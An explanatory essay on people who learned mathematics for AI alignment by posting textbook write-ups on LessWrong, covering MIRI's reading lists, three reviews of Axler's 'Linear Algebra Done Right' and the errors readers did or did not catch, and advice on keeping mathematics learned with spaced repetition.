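# Learning mathematics for AI alignment by writing up textbooks on LessWrong

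## What the textbook posts are, and the reading lists behind them

A textbook post is a public write-up of one textbook by someone who has just studied it. The writer goes through the main ideas, says where they got stuck, often works a few exercises, and evaluates the book. Since 2013, a small number of people have published such posts on LessWrong, a forum that grew up around the "Sequences", Eliezer Yudkowsky's series of essays on human reasoning. They studied the books because they wanted to work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend, and thought they didn't know enough mathematics.

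The idea that alignment is largely a mathematical problem came mostly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's best-known line of work, agent foundations, is mathematical research on what it means to reason, decide and have goals, without reference to any particular AI system.

Nate Soares gives a toy example in *A Guide to MIRI's Research* (2014). A short program represents the universe and contains an agent that picks one of three actions. Action One leads to the low outcome, Two to the medium one, and Three to the high one. The agent's goal is the high outcome, but its internal model lists Two as the way to get it, so it outputs Two and gets the medium outcome. It obviously should have output Three. But the agent is fixed code inside a fixed program, and it outputs Two on every run. Asking what "would happen" if it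 output Three therefore means asking what a program does when it does something it never does. Soares claims that nobody had a satisfactory theory of such questions, even assuming unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of the universe. Someone who thinks this is a real obstacle will want logic and computability theory more than programming experience.

### Helm's course list

Louie Helm, then at MIRI, drew up a list of subjects and books with some of the institute's interns, and it was circulating by the summer of 2013. Helm had first assumed that "Friendly AI", MIRI's older name for an AI that reliably benefits humanity, was a programming problem. He came to think it was "mostly a math problem", because nobody had yet formalized most of the theory behind self-reference, decision theory and general AI techniques. A colleague qualified this, saying that most of the open problems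 were still philosophy, and that the work was to turn them into mathematics and then solve it.

The list covers 22 subjects, starting with cognitive science and the psychology of biases, continuing through functional programming, linear algebra, set theory, algorithms, quantum computing and several kinds of probability, and ending with model theory and category theory. Helm gave a reason for each, and his reason for the logic courses is the most specific to MIRI. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. This is a problem for an AI that rewrites itself and needs a proof that the new version will reason soundly. If both versions reason in the same formal system, the AI would have to prove that system's consistency from within it, which the theorem rules out. Helm expected that a self-improving AI would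 have to get around this problem, and he offered the courses on incompleteness and metamathematics as training for whoever would work out how.

He also wrote that MIRI rarely heard from aspiring researchers who already knew most of this material, and that anyone who did should contact him or the project manager, Malo Bourgon. So the list was also a recruiting notice, and a reader could take it as a description of what MIRI wanted researchers to know.

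### Soares works through it

Soares was a software engineer at Google with degrees in computer science and economics. He reported in *The mechanics of my recent productivity*, written a few weeks later, that he put in slightly under 500 hours on top of his job between August 11 and December 12, 2013. In that time he read seven textbooks, finishing five, and studied a number of MIRI's papers. He read, did the exercises, and wrote out the hard parts in his own words. When he finished a book, he started the next one at once and drafted a review of the old one the following Sunday.

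In December he went to a MIRI workshop on logic, probability and reflection. He was invited for two days, with the option to stay if things went well, which they did. He helped the MIRI researcher Benja Fallenstein find a result about "tiling agents", which build successors that share their goals and reason as reliably as they do. The Gödel problem above is the main difficulty with such agents. MIRI made him a research associate (in practice, an unpaid collaborator), then a full-time researcher in April 2014 and executive director in June 2015.

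The story clearly inspired people, so Soares's starting point matters. He had won regional mathematics competitions at school, taken real analysis at college, and read about type theory and category theory for fun for years. He also credits part of his success to signaling his competence and drive to the right people. The reviews presumably helped with that, though he doesn't single them out.

Soares's reviews established the genre. The first book he picked up from the course list was a psychology anthology, *Heuristics and Biases*. His *Book Review* of it summarizes its 42 papers one by one and marks the most important chapters in green. Soares, who posts on LessWrong as So8res, wrote a much shorter *Book Review* of Paul Halmos's *Naïve Set Theory* in 2013. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, commented under it that "these book reviews are badass". In that review's closing notes, Soares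 already doubted the syllabus. His "wild guess" was that mathematical logic, model theory and provability theory mattered more than raw set theory. By February 2014, when he posted his *Book Review* of *Linear Algebra Done Right*, the form had settled into an account of his background, a summary of the chapters, and advice on who should read the book and what they could skip.

### The research guide

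Later in 2014 MIRI announced that Soares's guide replaced Helm's list and promised regular updates as new lines of research opened up. Helm had collected subjects that seemed useful or at least relevant, while Soares wanted to include only what a reader needed to follow MIRI's current papers, so he dropped numerical analysis, quantum computing, parallel computing and much else. At first he also left out AI textbooks, reasoning that MIRI's open problems didn't depend on them, but he later put one back.

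The guide opens with the basics. For three subjects, Soares assigns chapters instead of whole books: eighteen on set theory, four on computability and logic, and five on probability. The guide then covers probabilistic inference, statistics, machine learning (he suggests Andrew Ng's online course) and general AI. He also includes a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern that he considers essential. It concerns an agent with preferences over lotteries, where a lottery gives each outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ. If the preferences rank every pair of lotteries, contain no cycles, and satisfy two further conditions called continuity and independence, then the agent has a utility function u such that it prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility, the sum of the terms pᵢu(xᵢ). MIRI's work relied on this result constantly, though Soares acknowledged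 that researchers might eventually have to abandon the framework.

The rest of the guide consists of research topics, each with a reading list of papers. One topic is logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so it can't represent a reasoner who knows exactly how a machine works but hasn't had time to deduce where a ball dropped into it will come out. Soares told readers to learn the basics, pick one topic, and study it in depth. Arguably his most emphatic instruction was "Please do not grind away for the sake of grinding away". He told readers to skip what they already knew, drop a topic that bored them, and replace or skip a textbook they disliked.

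Soares described two ways into MIRI, and neither involved showing anyone a list of finished textbooks. A newcomer could get to know the staff at a workshop, though workshops were infrequent and had few places. Or they could find an open problem on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a site where researchers posted half-finished results, then solve it and post the solution.

### Where MIRI has sent newcomers since

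The regular updates did not come. In September 2016 MIRI noted in the guide that it covered only the agent foundations agenda, and that MIRI now had a second agenda, focused on machine learning, with its own document. In March 2019 MIRI acknowledged in a longer notice that it had changed the guide only slightly since 2015. It advised people with a computer science or software background to apply for its workshops and engineering jobs, which required no prior knowledge of the research. For everyone else it recommended the agent foundations introduction "Embedded Agency" and the "Alignment Research Field Guide", and suggested dipping into the old textbook and paper links afterwards. In the forum exchange *Question especially for MIRI folks*, someone who joined MIRI in 2015 wrote that nobody had really updated the reading list since before they arrived.

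The 2019 notice includes some advice on mathematics from the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant. He told people who asked what to study for agent foundations that he had found the introductory class in every subfield helpful and the later classes much less so. He also advised learning enough mathematics to understand all fixed point theorems, which he considered nearly the same answer.

A fixed point of a function f is an input x for which f(x) = x. Fixed points appear wherever something has to take account of itself. Suppose a forecaster announces the probability p that an agent will take some action, and the agent hears the forecast and then takes the action with probability f(p). The forecast is accurate only if f(p) = p. If f is continuous, an accurate forecast always exists, because f(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1, so it must equal 0 somewhere in that range.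 This is the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a result in topology. If f can jump, an accurate forecast may not exist. For example, if the agent acts whenever the forecast is below one half and refrains otherwise, every forecast is wrong.

Logic has its own fixed point theorem, the diagonal lemma. For any property of sentences that arithmetic can express, the lemma gives a sentence that is provably equivalent to the claim that this very sentence has the property. Gödel's incompleteness theorems follow from it. John Nash used another fixed point theorem to prove the existence of equilibria in games. A student who wants to understand all of these will read the opening chapters of topology, analysis, logic and order theory, and will have little reason to read the later ones.

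MIRI posted its last notice on the guide in June 2022. By then it was hiring less and had stopped running the workshops. It directed newcomers to the field guide, an essay on getting into independent research, and a set of recorded conversations among researchers. They could send further questions to Buck Shlegeris at Redwood Research or ask them on LessWrong.

In January 2026 the guide was still on MIRI's website with that notice at the top. MIRI has never formally withdrawn it, but hasn't recommended it as a starting point since 2019. MIRI now wants people to read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares wrote for the general public. In 2025 yams, in *yams's Shortform*, invited leaders of reading groups for the book to apply to MIRI for study questions, facilitation or free copies, and MIRI was promoting it on social media that October. Soares has stayed at MIRI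 throughout, and *Nate Soares*, his author page at the publisher Little, Brown, lists him as its president.

### Turner, Udell and the karma record

The longest run of textbook posts began when the guide was already out of date. Early in 2018 Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, became convinced that someone had to solve the alignment problem. He remembered little formal mathematics, and he started on the guide's books. Turner's *Set Up for Success* (2018) covers the same Halmos book that Soares had reviewed, and includes a warning about functions that is typical of the series. In set theory, a function from X to Y is just a set of ordered pairs (x, f(x)), one for each x in X. Turner, thinking like a programmer, had tried to work out how a function looks up its values, and he begged readers not to waste an hour the same way. Commenters liked this, and one offered to write mathematical explanations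 on request.

Others followed, including David Udell, whose *Math Upskilling Notes* (2022) collects posts on Halmos, Sheldon Axler's *Linear Algebra Done Right* and E. T. Jaynes's *Probability Theory*. Udell drew on the "old" MIRI research guide, a study plan by the alignment researcher John Wentworth and a LessWrong list of the best textbooks on every subject. Udell named the mathematics blogging of Turner, Zack Davis and Soares as the inspiration. Udell's *Linear Algebra Done Right, Axler* reads more like lecture notes than Soares's reviews do.

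Turner's series *Becoming Stronger*, posted under the name TurnTrout, is by far the largest. In May 2026 it had 22 posts, 15 of them about books. The table lists those 15 in order, with their karma (the score LessWrong readers give a post by voting) and number of comments.

| Subject or book | Karma | Comments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Naïve Set Theory* | 32 | 40 |
| *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* | 31 | 8 |
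| *Linear Algebra Done Right* | 40 | 12 |
| *All of Statistics* | 22 | 7 |
| Tao's *Analysis I* | 28 | 8 |
| *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* | 33 | 6 |
| Tao's *Analysis II* | 36 | 6 |
| *Computability and Logic* | 42 | 17 |
| *Judgment in Managerial Decision Making* | 24 | 6 |
| *Topology* | 30 | 4 |
| Ordinary differential equations | 39 | 5 |
| Functional analysis | 32 | 3 |
| Euclid's *Elements* | 126 | 17 |
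| *Modern Principles of Economics* | 81 | 64 |
| *The Manga Guide to Physiology* | 26 | 3 |

The first twelve posts, up to functional analysis, scored between 22 and 42 each, for a total of 389. Turner's later post of advice on self-teaching scored 376 alone.

Karma measures how many readers came across a post and liked it enough to vote, and far more people can use tips on studying than can follow a post on functional analysis. Voters don't have to check a proof, and the score doesn't depend on whether the writer still knew the material a year later. The scores therefore don't show that the advice was worth twelve textbooks. They also depend on the audience. The Alignment Forum, a companion site for alignment researchers, keeps its own scores, and TurnTrout's posts on set theory and linear algebra have 8 and 9 there.

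Soares, Turner and Udell all reviewed the same two books, which allows a slightly better comparison. Their posts on *Naïve Set Theory* got 52, 32 and 11 karma respectively, and their posts on *Linear Algebra Done Right* got 58, 40 and 57. The scores for the first book suggest that readers were losing interest, but those for the second don't. With numbers this small, probably all one can say is that a few dozen points is normal for a textbook post, and that a low score is weak evidence against its author.

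Udell's series is the last known to draw on MIRI's list. Turner added a book post in about 2025, but it covered the manga guide to physiology, a subject that neither Helm nor Soares recommended.

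## How a textbook post is made: three write-ups of "Linear Algebra Done Right"

Linear algebra is the study of vectors and of linear maps, which are functions T between spaces of vectors such that T(v + w) = T(v) + T(w) and T(av) = aT(v) for every number a. A first course usually teaches it as calculation with matrices, which are grids of numbers. Sheldon Axler's *Linear Algebra Done Right*, which about 400 institutions have adopted, is meant for a second course and consists largely of proofs. Axler works with the maps themselves and leaves determinants, which most courses introduce early, until the last chapter.

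Soares reviewed the second edition in 2014. He starts with his own background, because he thinks a reader needs it to make sense of a review. He had briefly studied linear algebra in a college discrete mathematics course and could use the standard tools without understanding them. He then goes through the ten chapters in order. The most useful passage is probably the one on what a matrix is, since Soares had previously had only a vague idea that a matrix encoded several equations at once. A basis is a minimal set of vectors from which you can build all the others, and a linear map is completely determined by what it does to a basis. For example, if a linear map of the plane sends (1, 0) to (2, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 3), those two results are the columns of its matrix, which has rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). Since (1, 1) is the sum of the two basis vectors, the map has to send it to (2, 0) + (1, 3)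 = (3, 3).

He ends by advising readers to read chapters 3, 5 and 6 closely and do their exercises, to read chapters 7 and 8 but probably skip the exercises, and to skim chapter 9 and most of chapter 10.

Turner's *The First Rung* (2018) is about the third edition, which has almost three times as many exercises. Turner notes that Soares had already reviewed the book and says he will concentrate on what he found hardest. Most chapters get one joking sentence and then a paragraph on whatever he got stuck on. In chapter 1, for example, he couldn't parse the definition of f + g for two functions f and g. He still thought of functions as a programmer does, which had already held him up for an hour in Halmos, and he was looking for a step that runs f, runs g and adds the results. But f + g is just another set of pairs, (x, f(x) + g(x)). He also warns readers off an exercise on page 156, because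 Axler doesn't explain how to do it until chapter 10.

Udell describes *Linear Algebra Done Right, Axler* as a brisk walkthrough of the highlights. It has definitions, theorems quoted with page numbers, and short intuitive glosses in between. Two chapters, on polynomials and on operators on complex vector spaces, have a heading with nothing under it. (An operator is a linear map from a space to itself.)

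Soares's write-up is the best of the three for someone deciding whether to read Axler's book. Turner's is more useful to someone already stuck in chapter 3, and Udell's to someone who finished the book last year and wants to review the definitions.

### Turner's procedure

Turner describes his working method in the most detail. The third edition has 561 exercises, and he reports doing nearly every one, though he adds in a footnote that he did only a random 15% of those in chapters 8 to 10, because he was getting much less out of each additional problem. In the first seven chapters, he skipped a problem only if he was confident it would teach him nothing, or if it needed calculus that he had forgotten and didn't want to relearn in a hurry.

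He spent 10 to 20 minutes on a problem alone. If he was getting nowhere, he looked for a small hint, then worked out what he should have noticed and where he should have been looking. He thought this taught him more than reading the solution. If he could sketch a solid proof in his head, he didn't write it down. In both cases he checked himself against solutions other people had posted online, and he warned that some of those were wrong. He needed fewer hints as he went on, even though the problems got harder.

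Turner cites in support the psychologists Rohrer and Pashler, who concluded that students should study material in a session until they have mastered it, but that continuing to study it immediately afterwards is inefficient. This is an odd argument for doing hundreds of exercises and fits his 15% sample better.

A commenter working through the same book asked how long it took. Turner answered that he had spent at most three hours on each set of about 20 exercises, which would come to 84 hours for the whole book, though he put his real total somewhat lower. For most exercises he had the outline of a proof within a minute, but some took half an hour or more. He had also seen the material of the first three chapters in college. The commenter had already spent between 12 and 22 hours and was on the first exercises of chapter 2, so Turner's pace is not a reliable guide for planning.

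Turner published the post exactly four weeks after his previous one, which covered the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In that time he also spent a week at the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, and a few days on a statistics textbook. He guessed that he would have needed less than half the time without the many proofs he had set himself.

Checking proofs is the weak point in the procedure. Students can check a number against a posted solution, but two correct proofs of the same theorem may look nothing alike, so they have to judge whether a gap in their own proof matters. Turner wrote that he badly wanted to take shortcuts when proving a result he already knew to be true. He linked a sample of his proofs for others to look at, but none of the comments discusses one.

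Later students have had more help, and getting work checked is now the easiest problem of studying alone to fix. *Linear algebra self-study* (2024) describes three months with the same edition, using homework lists from Brown and Berkeley. The writer finished 167 of the 197 assigned problems and gave up on the other 30. ChatGPT, running GPT-4, usually checked the proofs well, but it struggled with proofs by contradiction and never gave good hints. A friend with a mathematics degree gave much better ones. GPT-4 is an old model, so these complaints are probably weak evidence about current ones.

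Turner's last step was to publish what he hadn't known. In a deep learning class he had struggled to remember what an eigenvalue was, and he suspected he wasn't the only one. But the first person to admit confusion feels they lose status, so everyone keeps quiet. When he started asking anyway, the others seemed relieved. He thought LessWrong could also intimidate newcomers, and he hoped that writing "I forgot eigenvalues. I fixed it" would make it easier for them. He also told readers that the posts give a distorted picture of him because they cover only his weak points.

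### The double dual, with numbers

The third edition has a section on dual spaces, and Turner's explanation of the double dual is a good example of what he means by an insight.

A functional on the plane V is a linear map that takes a vector in V and returns a number. One example is f(x, y) = 2x − y. For the vector v = (3, 4), f(v) = 2·3 − 4 = 2. You can add functionals and multiply them by numbers, so they form a vector space of their own, called the dual space, V′.

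Since V′ is a vector space, it has functionals too. They take a functional on V as input and return a number, and together they form the double dual, V″. Each vector v in V gives a familiar example. Instead of holding f fixed in the expression f(v) and letting v vary, you can hold v fixed and let f vary. This gives the rule "evaluate at v", which Axler writes as Λv. With v = (3, 4), Λv sends f to 2 and g(x, y) = x + y to 7. It sends f + g, which is the functional 3x, to 9 = 2 + 7, as linearity requires.

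Turner called this currying, the programming term for supplying one input to a two-input function and getting back a function of the other input. For a reader who has written code, the word is probably more helpful than the formal definition.

He doesn't say whether V″ contains anything besides evaluations at vectors, but for the plane it doesn't. Every functional on V is a linear combination of the coordinate functionals p(x, y) = x and q(x, y) = y. Here f = 2p − q. If a member of V″ sends p to 3 and q to 4, then by linearity it sends f to 2·3 − 4 = 2, and it agrees with evaluation at (3, 4) on every functional. So each member of V″ corresponds to one vector in V, and the same argument works in any finite number of dimensions.

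Another commenter asked what dual maps were for, and whether their only purpose was to prove that a matrix has equally many independent rows and independent columns. The commenter feared that, if so, a lot of exercise time had been wasted. Axler gives part of the answer in chapter 6, where he proves that on a finite-dimensional space with an inner product (a generalized dot product), every functional amounts to taking the inner product with one fixed vector. For f that vector is (2, −1), since 2x − y is the dot product of (x, y) with (2, −1). Turner doesn't make this connection in his explanation or his chapter summaries.

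### What readers corrected

In the chapter on polynomials, Axler remarks that from degree 5 upwards there is no formula that gives a polynomial's zeros, though computers can approximate them. Turner quoted the remark and called it an "incomputability result". The result surprised him so much that he began to suspect he was as oblivious to the world as the cats he lived with.

He had misread it. Quintic equations have no general formula in radicals, meaning one that uses only the four arithmetic operations and the extraction of roots. The equation x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 has no solution of that kind, but it has a real root near 1.167 that is easy to find. Newton's method replaces a guess x by x − (x⁵ − x − 1)/(5x⁴ − 1). Starting from 1.2, it gives 1.1692 and then 1.1673, which is right to four decimal places. According to *Unknown Quantity* (2006), a history of algebra, Muslim mathematicians of the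 tenth and eleventh centuries knew techniques for approximating such a root to any desired accuracy.

One commenter pointed out that if "exact formula" allowed only the four arithmetic operations, x² = 2 would have no exact solution either, and nobody finds that mysterious. Another reader, daozaich, wrote a post about the misunderstanding, *on exact mathematical formulae*, which argues that what counts as an explicit solution is a convention that has changed over time. Mathematicians came to accept square roots, then higher roots, and later functions such as the exponential, each time because the new object turned up so often that people developed an intuition for it. A century ago they also treated elliptic integrals as explicit, but most mathematicians now don't learn them. On this view, the theorem is about one historical list of permitted operations, and the theory behind it is valuable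 mainly for what it reveals about the structure of polynomial equations.

In the comments on that post, someone proposed computability as the more natural concept. A number is computable if a program can calculate it to any desired accuracy. As daozaich replied, this isn't what people mean by "explicit". But computability does settle Turner's case, because all roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients are computable.

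Turner added a link to daozaich's post under the passage. Later he studied group theory and Galois theory, the subjects that explain the result, and came back to the comments to laugh at how "adorably ignorant" he had been in 2018. Because of his mistake, he and other readers got a better explanation than Axler's remark contains. A LessWrong moderator curated daozaich's post, which means it was featured for the whole site.

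Udell's readers found more ordinary slips. Udell had written that when a matrix has only zeros below its diagonal, the "eigenvectors" are the diagonal entries, and Erik Jenner pointed out that this should be "eigenvalues". An eigenvector of an operator is a nonzero vector that the operator multiplies by a number, and that number is the eigenvalue. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3) has eigenvalues 2 and 3, its diagonal entries. Its eigenvectors are the nonzero multiples of (1, 0), which it sends to (2, 0), and of (1, 1), which it sends to (3, 3).

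Jenner's other correction matters more because the error was clearly not a typo. Udell had explained that the determinant is negative when an operator flips all the vectors. But in the plane, the operator that sends every v to −v flips them all and has determinant (−1)² = 1. It rotates the plane by 180 degrees. A negative determinant means the operator reverses orientation, as when you turn a sheet of paper over. Udell thanked Jenner and changed both passages.

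Oliver Sourbut caught an error in Udell's definition of an invariant subspace. A subspace S is invariant under f if f sends every vector in S to some vector in S, but Udell had required f to leave each vector in S unchanged. By that definition, the line through (1, 1) would not be invariant under the matrix above, since (1, 1) moves to (3, 3), and invariant lines would no longer correspond to eigenvectors. Udell's post now has the right definition.

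### What nobody corrected

Soares writes that Jordan form is a nice kind of matrix available to "nilpotent" operators, those for which some power is zero. This is wrong, because one of the main theorems of linear algebra is that every operator on a finite-dimensional complex space has a matrix in Jordan form in a suitable basis. Such a matrix has eigenvalues on the diagonal, some 1s directly above the diagonal, and zeros everywhere else.

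The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 2) is in Jordan form but isn't nilpotent, because the diagonal entries of its pth power are 2ᵖ, which is never zero. Subtracting 2 from each diagonal entry gives the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), whose square is zero. The usual proof of the theorem deals with nilpotent pieces like this one first and then adds the eigenvalues back, which may explain the slip.

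Commenters on Soares's review recommend other algebra books, describe taking a course based on Axler, and explain what changed in the third edition. None of them mentions Jordan form, and the review still contains the false statement of the theorem. Turner's post only lists Jordan form among the topics of chapter 8, and Udell left that chapter blank, so someone could read all three posts and come away with a false version of the theorem or none at all.

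Udell's post also still contains an error. The singular values of an operator f measure how much it stretches space along certain perpendicular directions. For the map that sends (x, y) to (2x, 3y), they are 2 and 3. In general, they are the eigenvalues of the square root of f\*f, where f\* is the adjoint of f, a map defined through the inner product. Each eigenvalue is counted as many times as it has linearly independent eigenvectors. Udell leaves out the square root and counts eigenvectors of f\*f instead. In the example, f\*f multiplies the two directions by 4 and 9, so it has no eigenvectors for 2 or 3, and Udell's formula would count each singular value zero times. None of the six comments mentions the error.

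Whether a mistake in a textbook post gets fixed therefore seems to depend mostly on luck. Turner's mistake was conspicuous and philosophically interesting, and Udell happened to get two careful readers. Soares's is in the final sentence of a dense chapter summary, where readers who know the theorem well enough to notice will be skimming. Textbooks have errors too, but someone is responsible for correcting them. In *Linear Algebra Done Right, fourth edition*, Axler lists every typo he knows of in the print version, including a theorem in which V and W were swapped, and he had corrected them all in the free PDF dated 14 January 2026.

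### What a post is worth to its writer and its readers

The main benefit of publishing for the writer is contact with people who know more. Under Turner's post, a graduate student who had helped teach linear algebra for almost five years offered to answer math questions from anyone on the site. Turner also used the post to look for study partners. He could have done the exercises without publishing, but he would have had to find the quintic mistake himself, and it took him a while to get to Galois theory.

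Readers mostly get help choosing a book and some warning of where they will get stuck. Soares and Turner both loved Axler's approach, but people who like abstract proofs are more likely to finish a book of them and write it up, so their praise is weaker evidence that other readers will like it. *NaiveTortoise’s Short Form Feed* describes doing many of the exercises and liking the book less than the LessWrong reviewers did. NaiveTortoise wanted more examples and some discussion of how to compute eigenvalues in practice, and was learning better from Georgi Shilov's more concrete *Linear Algebra*. *Linear algebra self-study* finds Terence Tao's lecture notes about as rigorous as Axler and much easier to understand. Having already worked through Axler could explain this, but the post attributes it to Tao trying to minimize confusion while Axler was trying to write an elegant book. One of Soares's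 commenters, who was glad to have learned the subject from Axler at university, still said that students need to get more practice in computation elsewhere.

A post can't replace the exercises. Another of Soares's commenters complained that people who only read such books don't learn the material, but believe they have gained a "qualitative understanding". Turner had a similar experience. Before starting the book, he watched a popular animated video on eigenvectors and came away with a vague "understanding" (the quotation marks are his). He watched it again after the first part of chapter 5, having done hundreds of proofs, and the same pictures now seemed to show how the world works. This is one person's impression, but it compares the same explanation before and after the work, and someone who has only read Turner's post hasn't done that work.

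Axler has put the fourth edition of *Linear Algebra Done Right* online for free, with more than 250 new exercises. He gives his solutions only to instructors. There is also an online collection of answers that he has not endorsed, and students should treat it with the same caution that Turner recommended in 2018.

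## How to keep the mathematics you learn

In early 2020 an interviewer asked Turner to integrate x log x. He made no progress and failed the interview, even though he had already posted about both volumes of Tao's *Analysis* and had brushed up on calculus the previous spring.

The usual method is integration by parts, which reverses the product rule for derivatives: ∫ u dv = uv − ∫ v du. With u = log x and dv = x dx, we get du = dx/x and v = x²/2. The integral becomes (x²/2) log x − ∫ (x/2) dx, which is (x²/2) log x − x²/4 plus a constant.

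Turner tells this story in *Lessons I've Learned from Self-Teaching* (2021). He had come to think that the textbooks had taught him to read and write proofs, but that he had forgotten roughly 95% of their content. When he returned to a graph theory book four months after reading a third of it, he barely recognized the material that had been new to him. He did remember real analysis, which he used regularly in his research. The 95% is his impression, not a measurement, although the interview did test what he remembered.

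One commenter hadn't used integration by parts in years and had forgotten the formula, but still found the integral of x log x. The derivative of x² log x is 2x log x + x, so half of x² log x is nearly right, and subtracting x²/4 removes the extra x/2 from the derivative. Turner's problem may therefore not have been a missing formula. He may have needed more practice with derivatives, which a flashcard of the formula would not have given him.

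### Why finishing the book doesn't reveal the problem

Textbook exercises come right after the explanation they depend on. A student doing the exercises for a chapter on eigenvalues read the relevant theorem an hour ago and knows that the answer will involve eigenvalues. The write-up follows soon afterwards, when the writer has the book open and knows the material as well as they ever will.

Doing well at this stage can even mislead you about how much you will remember. *A Meta-analytic Review of the Effectiveness of Spacing and Retrieval Practice* (Murray, Horner and Göbel, 2025) describes an experiment on multiplying fractions in which students who followed worked examples did better on an immediate test, but students who had to recall the procedure themselves remembered more of it later. Passing assignments is not a much better sign of learning. *This Year I Tried To Teach Myself Math.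 How Did It Go?* describes passing the coding assignments in a machine learning course while barely knowing high school algebra.

Turner also admits to finishing books partly because "I read these 10 textbooks" looks better on a résumé than a list of parts of books. An easy way to check how much you remember is to pick a few exercises at random from a book you finished six months ago and try them with the book closed.

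### Turner's five remedies

Turner's most important advice is to use spaced repetition, which means reviewing an item at growing intervals, each time before you forget it. The flashcard program Anki schedules the reviews. In college he had used Anki to learn to read 2,136 Japanese characters in 90 days. He hadn't used it for mathematics, because he had once tried and failed to use it to memorize dozens of lines of code for a sorting algorithm.

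He makes flashcards only for concepts he already understands. Most of them are now a short sentence with a gap, such as a definition with its second half missing. He also adds examples small enough to work out in his head. On a calculation card, he passes himself if he followed the right steps, even if he got the arithmetic wrong. A year after posting, he added a correction saying that his sample cards on representation theory had been far too long and that he had forgotten them.

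A commenter who had reviewed 100 to 200 Anki cards for months objected that the material often didn't stick, and that spending time on understanding something deeply was more useful. Turner answered that he does both, and uses the cards to keep the understanding. The commenter then said that the disagreement probably depended on how much you would forget without Anki. Turner was forgetting nearly everything without it, so they could both be right.

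His second remedy is to read several textbooks at once, advice he had ignored when Qiaochu Yuan gave it to him early on. Mathematics books build on themselves quickly, and alternating between subjects gives the reader time to absorb each idea before the next chapter depends on it.

Turner also tells readers not to finish books. Crucial concepts turn up everywhere, so you will find out if you skipped one, and he thinks 20% of the concepts and exercises give 80% of the benefit. A commenter objected that people tend to skip the hardest exercises, and there is no reason to think the easy ones are the valuable 20%. Turner suggested choosing exercises by a mechanical rule, such as every fifth one, and reading the rest. I think this fixes the bias toward easy exercises, though it gives up on finding the best 20%.

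The fourth remedy is to start with easier books. Someone who studies fluid mechanics without knowing partial differential equations has to learn the equations, the physics, and how both relate to actual water at once. Turner would rather first read a book without calculus, learn why logs float, and add the mathematics later, so that he is confused about only one thing at a time.

Finally, he recommends accepting approximate models. In 2019 he gave up on a high school chemistry book in chapter 2. The book said that its picture of electrons orbiting a nucleus was wrong, and he got stuck trying to understand the quantum mechanics behind the correct one. He now thinks he should have accepted the wrong picture, noted his confusion and carried on.

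Someone who assessed the post for LessWrong's annual review still used this advice and endorsed all of it except spaced repetition, which Turner considers the most important part. The reviewer had tried several times to start a spaced repetition habit, each time working out why the last attempt had failed, but had never kept it up.

### How much work the flashcards are

Adding a constant number of cards every day doesn't quite keep your average workload constant, although Turner says it does. A simplified schedule shows why.

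Suppose you first review a card after 1 day, and each interval is 2.5 times the previous one. You then review the card when it is 1, 3.5, and 9.75 days old, and so on. At its nth review, it is (2.5ⁿ − 1)/1.5 days old. If you add ten cards a day and never forget one, you get ten more reviews per day each time your oldest cards reach another of these ages.

| From day | Reviews per day |
| --- | --- |
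| 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 30 |
| 26 | 40 |
| 65 | 50 |
| 163 | 60 |
| 407 | 70 |
| 1,017 | 80 |

So there are about 40 reviews on day 30 and 60 on day 365. The number of daily reviews grows with the logarithm of time, so it never levels off. Turner's claim is a decent approximation for someone who has used Anki for a year, but a poor one for the first month, when the number of daily reviews quadruples and the habit is newest.

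The model fits his own numbers quite well. He had made about 900 cards in 71 days, or roughly 13 a day. At that rate, the model predicts about 63 reviews a day by day 71, and Anki had scheduled 58 for his next day.

Forgetting a card adds to your reviews, because a card you fail goes back to short intervals. *An Opinionated Guide to Using Anki Correctly* recommends allowing for ten reviews per new card, so ten new cards a day would mean 100 daily reviews. To avoid the Anki "death spiral", in which reviews pile up until the user gives up, it recommends adding fewer new cards and keeping them shorter. You can also reduce reviews by accepting lower recall. *Spaced repetition recap* simulated a year of ten new cards a day with a Japanese vocabulary deck and found that aiming for 70% recall instead of 90% required far fewer reviews.

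The number of daily reviews falls if you add fewer cards. In the comments on *An Opinionated Guide to Using Anki Correctly*, someone who had used Anki for nearly seven years reported starting at 200 reviews a day, peaking at about 400 for a year, and now doing 60.

A commenter on Turner's post reports using Anki on 362 days of a year, for an average of 19 minutes a day. That is about 115 hours, which is more than Turner spent on the exercises in Axler, and it is probably an underestimate. The commenter suspected that the reviews had taken longer, and someone who tracks their time separately replied that Anki always shows less than they measure, perhaps because it stops counting when you turn the card over. Turner reported about 30 minutes a day, while Anki's statistics gave him an average of 12, although his reviews had also been increasing over the period.

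I think 115 hours is a reasonable amount of time to spend for someone who will need the material and isn't using it yet. For material you use every week, most of that time is wasted, as Turner's experience with real analysis suggests.

### Soares on getting through a hard book

Soares's advice is mostly about understanding mathematics, which has to happen before you can retain it. He wrote *On learning difficult things* (2013) about ten weeks into the course list, after struggling with a book on model theory, which studies the relation between formal sentences and the mathematical structures in which they are true. It was the first time a textbook chapter had made no sense to him at all.

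He needed about three passes per chapter. On the first he looked up words and symbols and checked each proof one step at a time, and ended up believing the results without understanding them. On the second he learned what the theorems meant, but they still seemed to follow one another at random. On the third he worked out what problem the chapter was solving and why anyone would want these theorems in particular. He says he doesn't retain a theorem until he knows this. After that the next chapter felt less arbitrary.

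When he still couldn't do the exercises, he wrote an explanation of the material in a text file. He sketched the proofs in his own words, said why they mattered and tried to motivate each idea, and this showed him where he only thought he had learned something. Problems often went from "unapproachable" to "easy" in one go. He never posted the file, because it followed the book too closely.

Soares's first piece of advice was to study with a friend. He lost hours to tiny errors, such as misreading a symbol, that anyone looking over his shoulder could have corrected in seconds. The friend doesn't need to know more than you do, as long as they make different mistakes. Soares had not managed to do this himself because nobody he knew had the time or patience.

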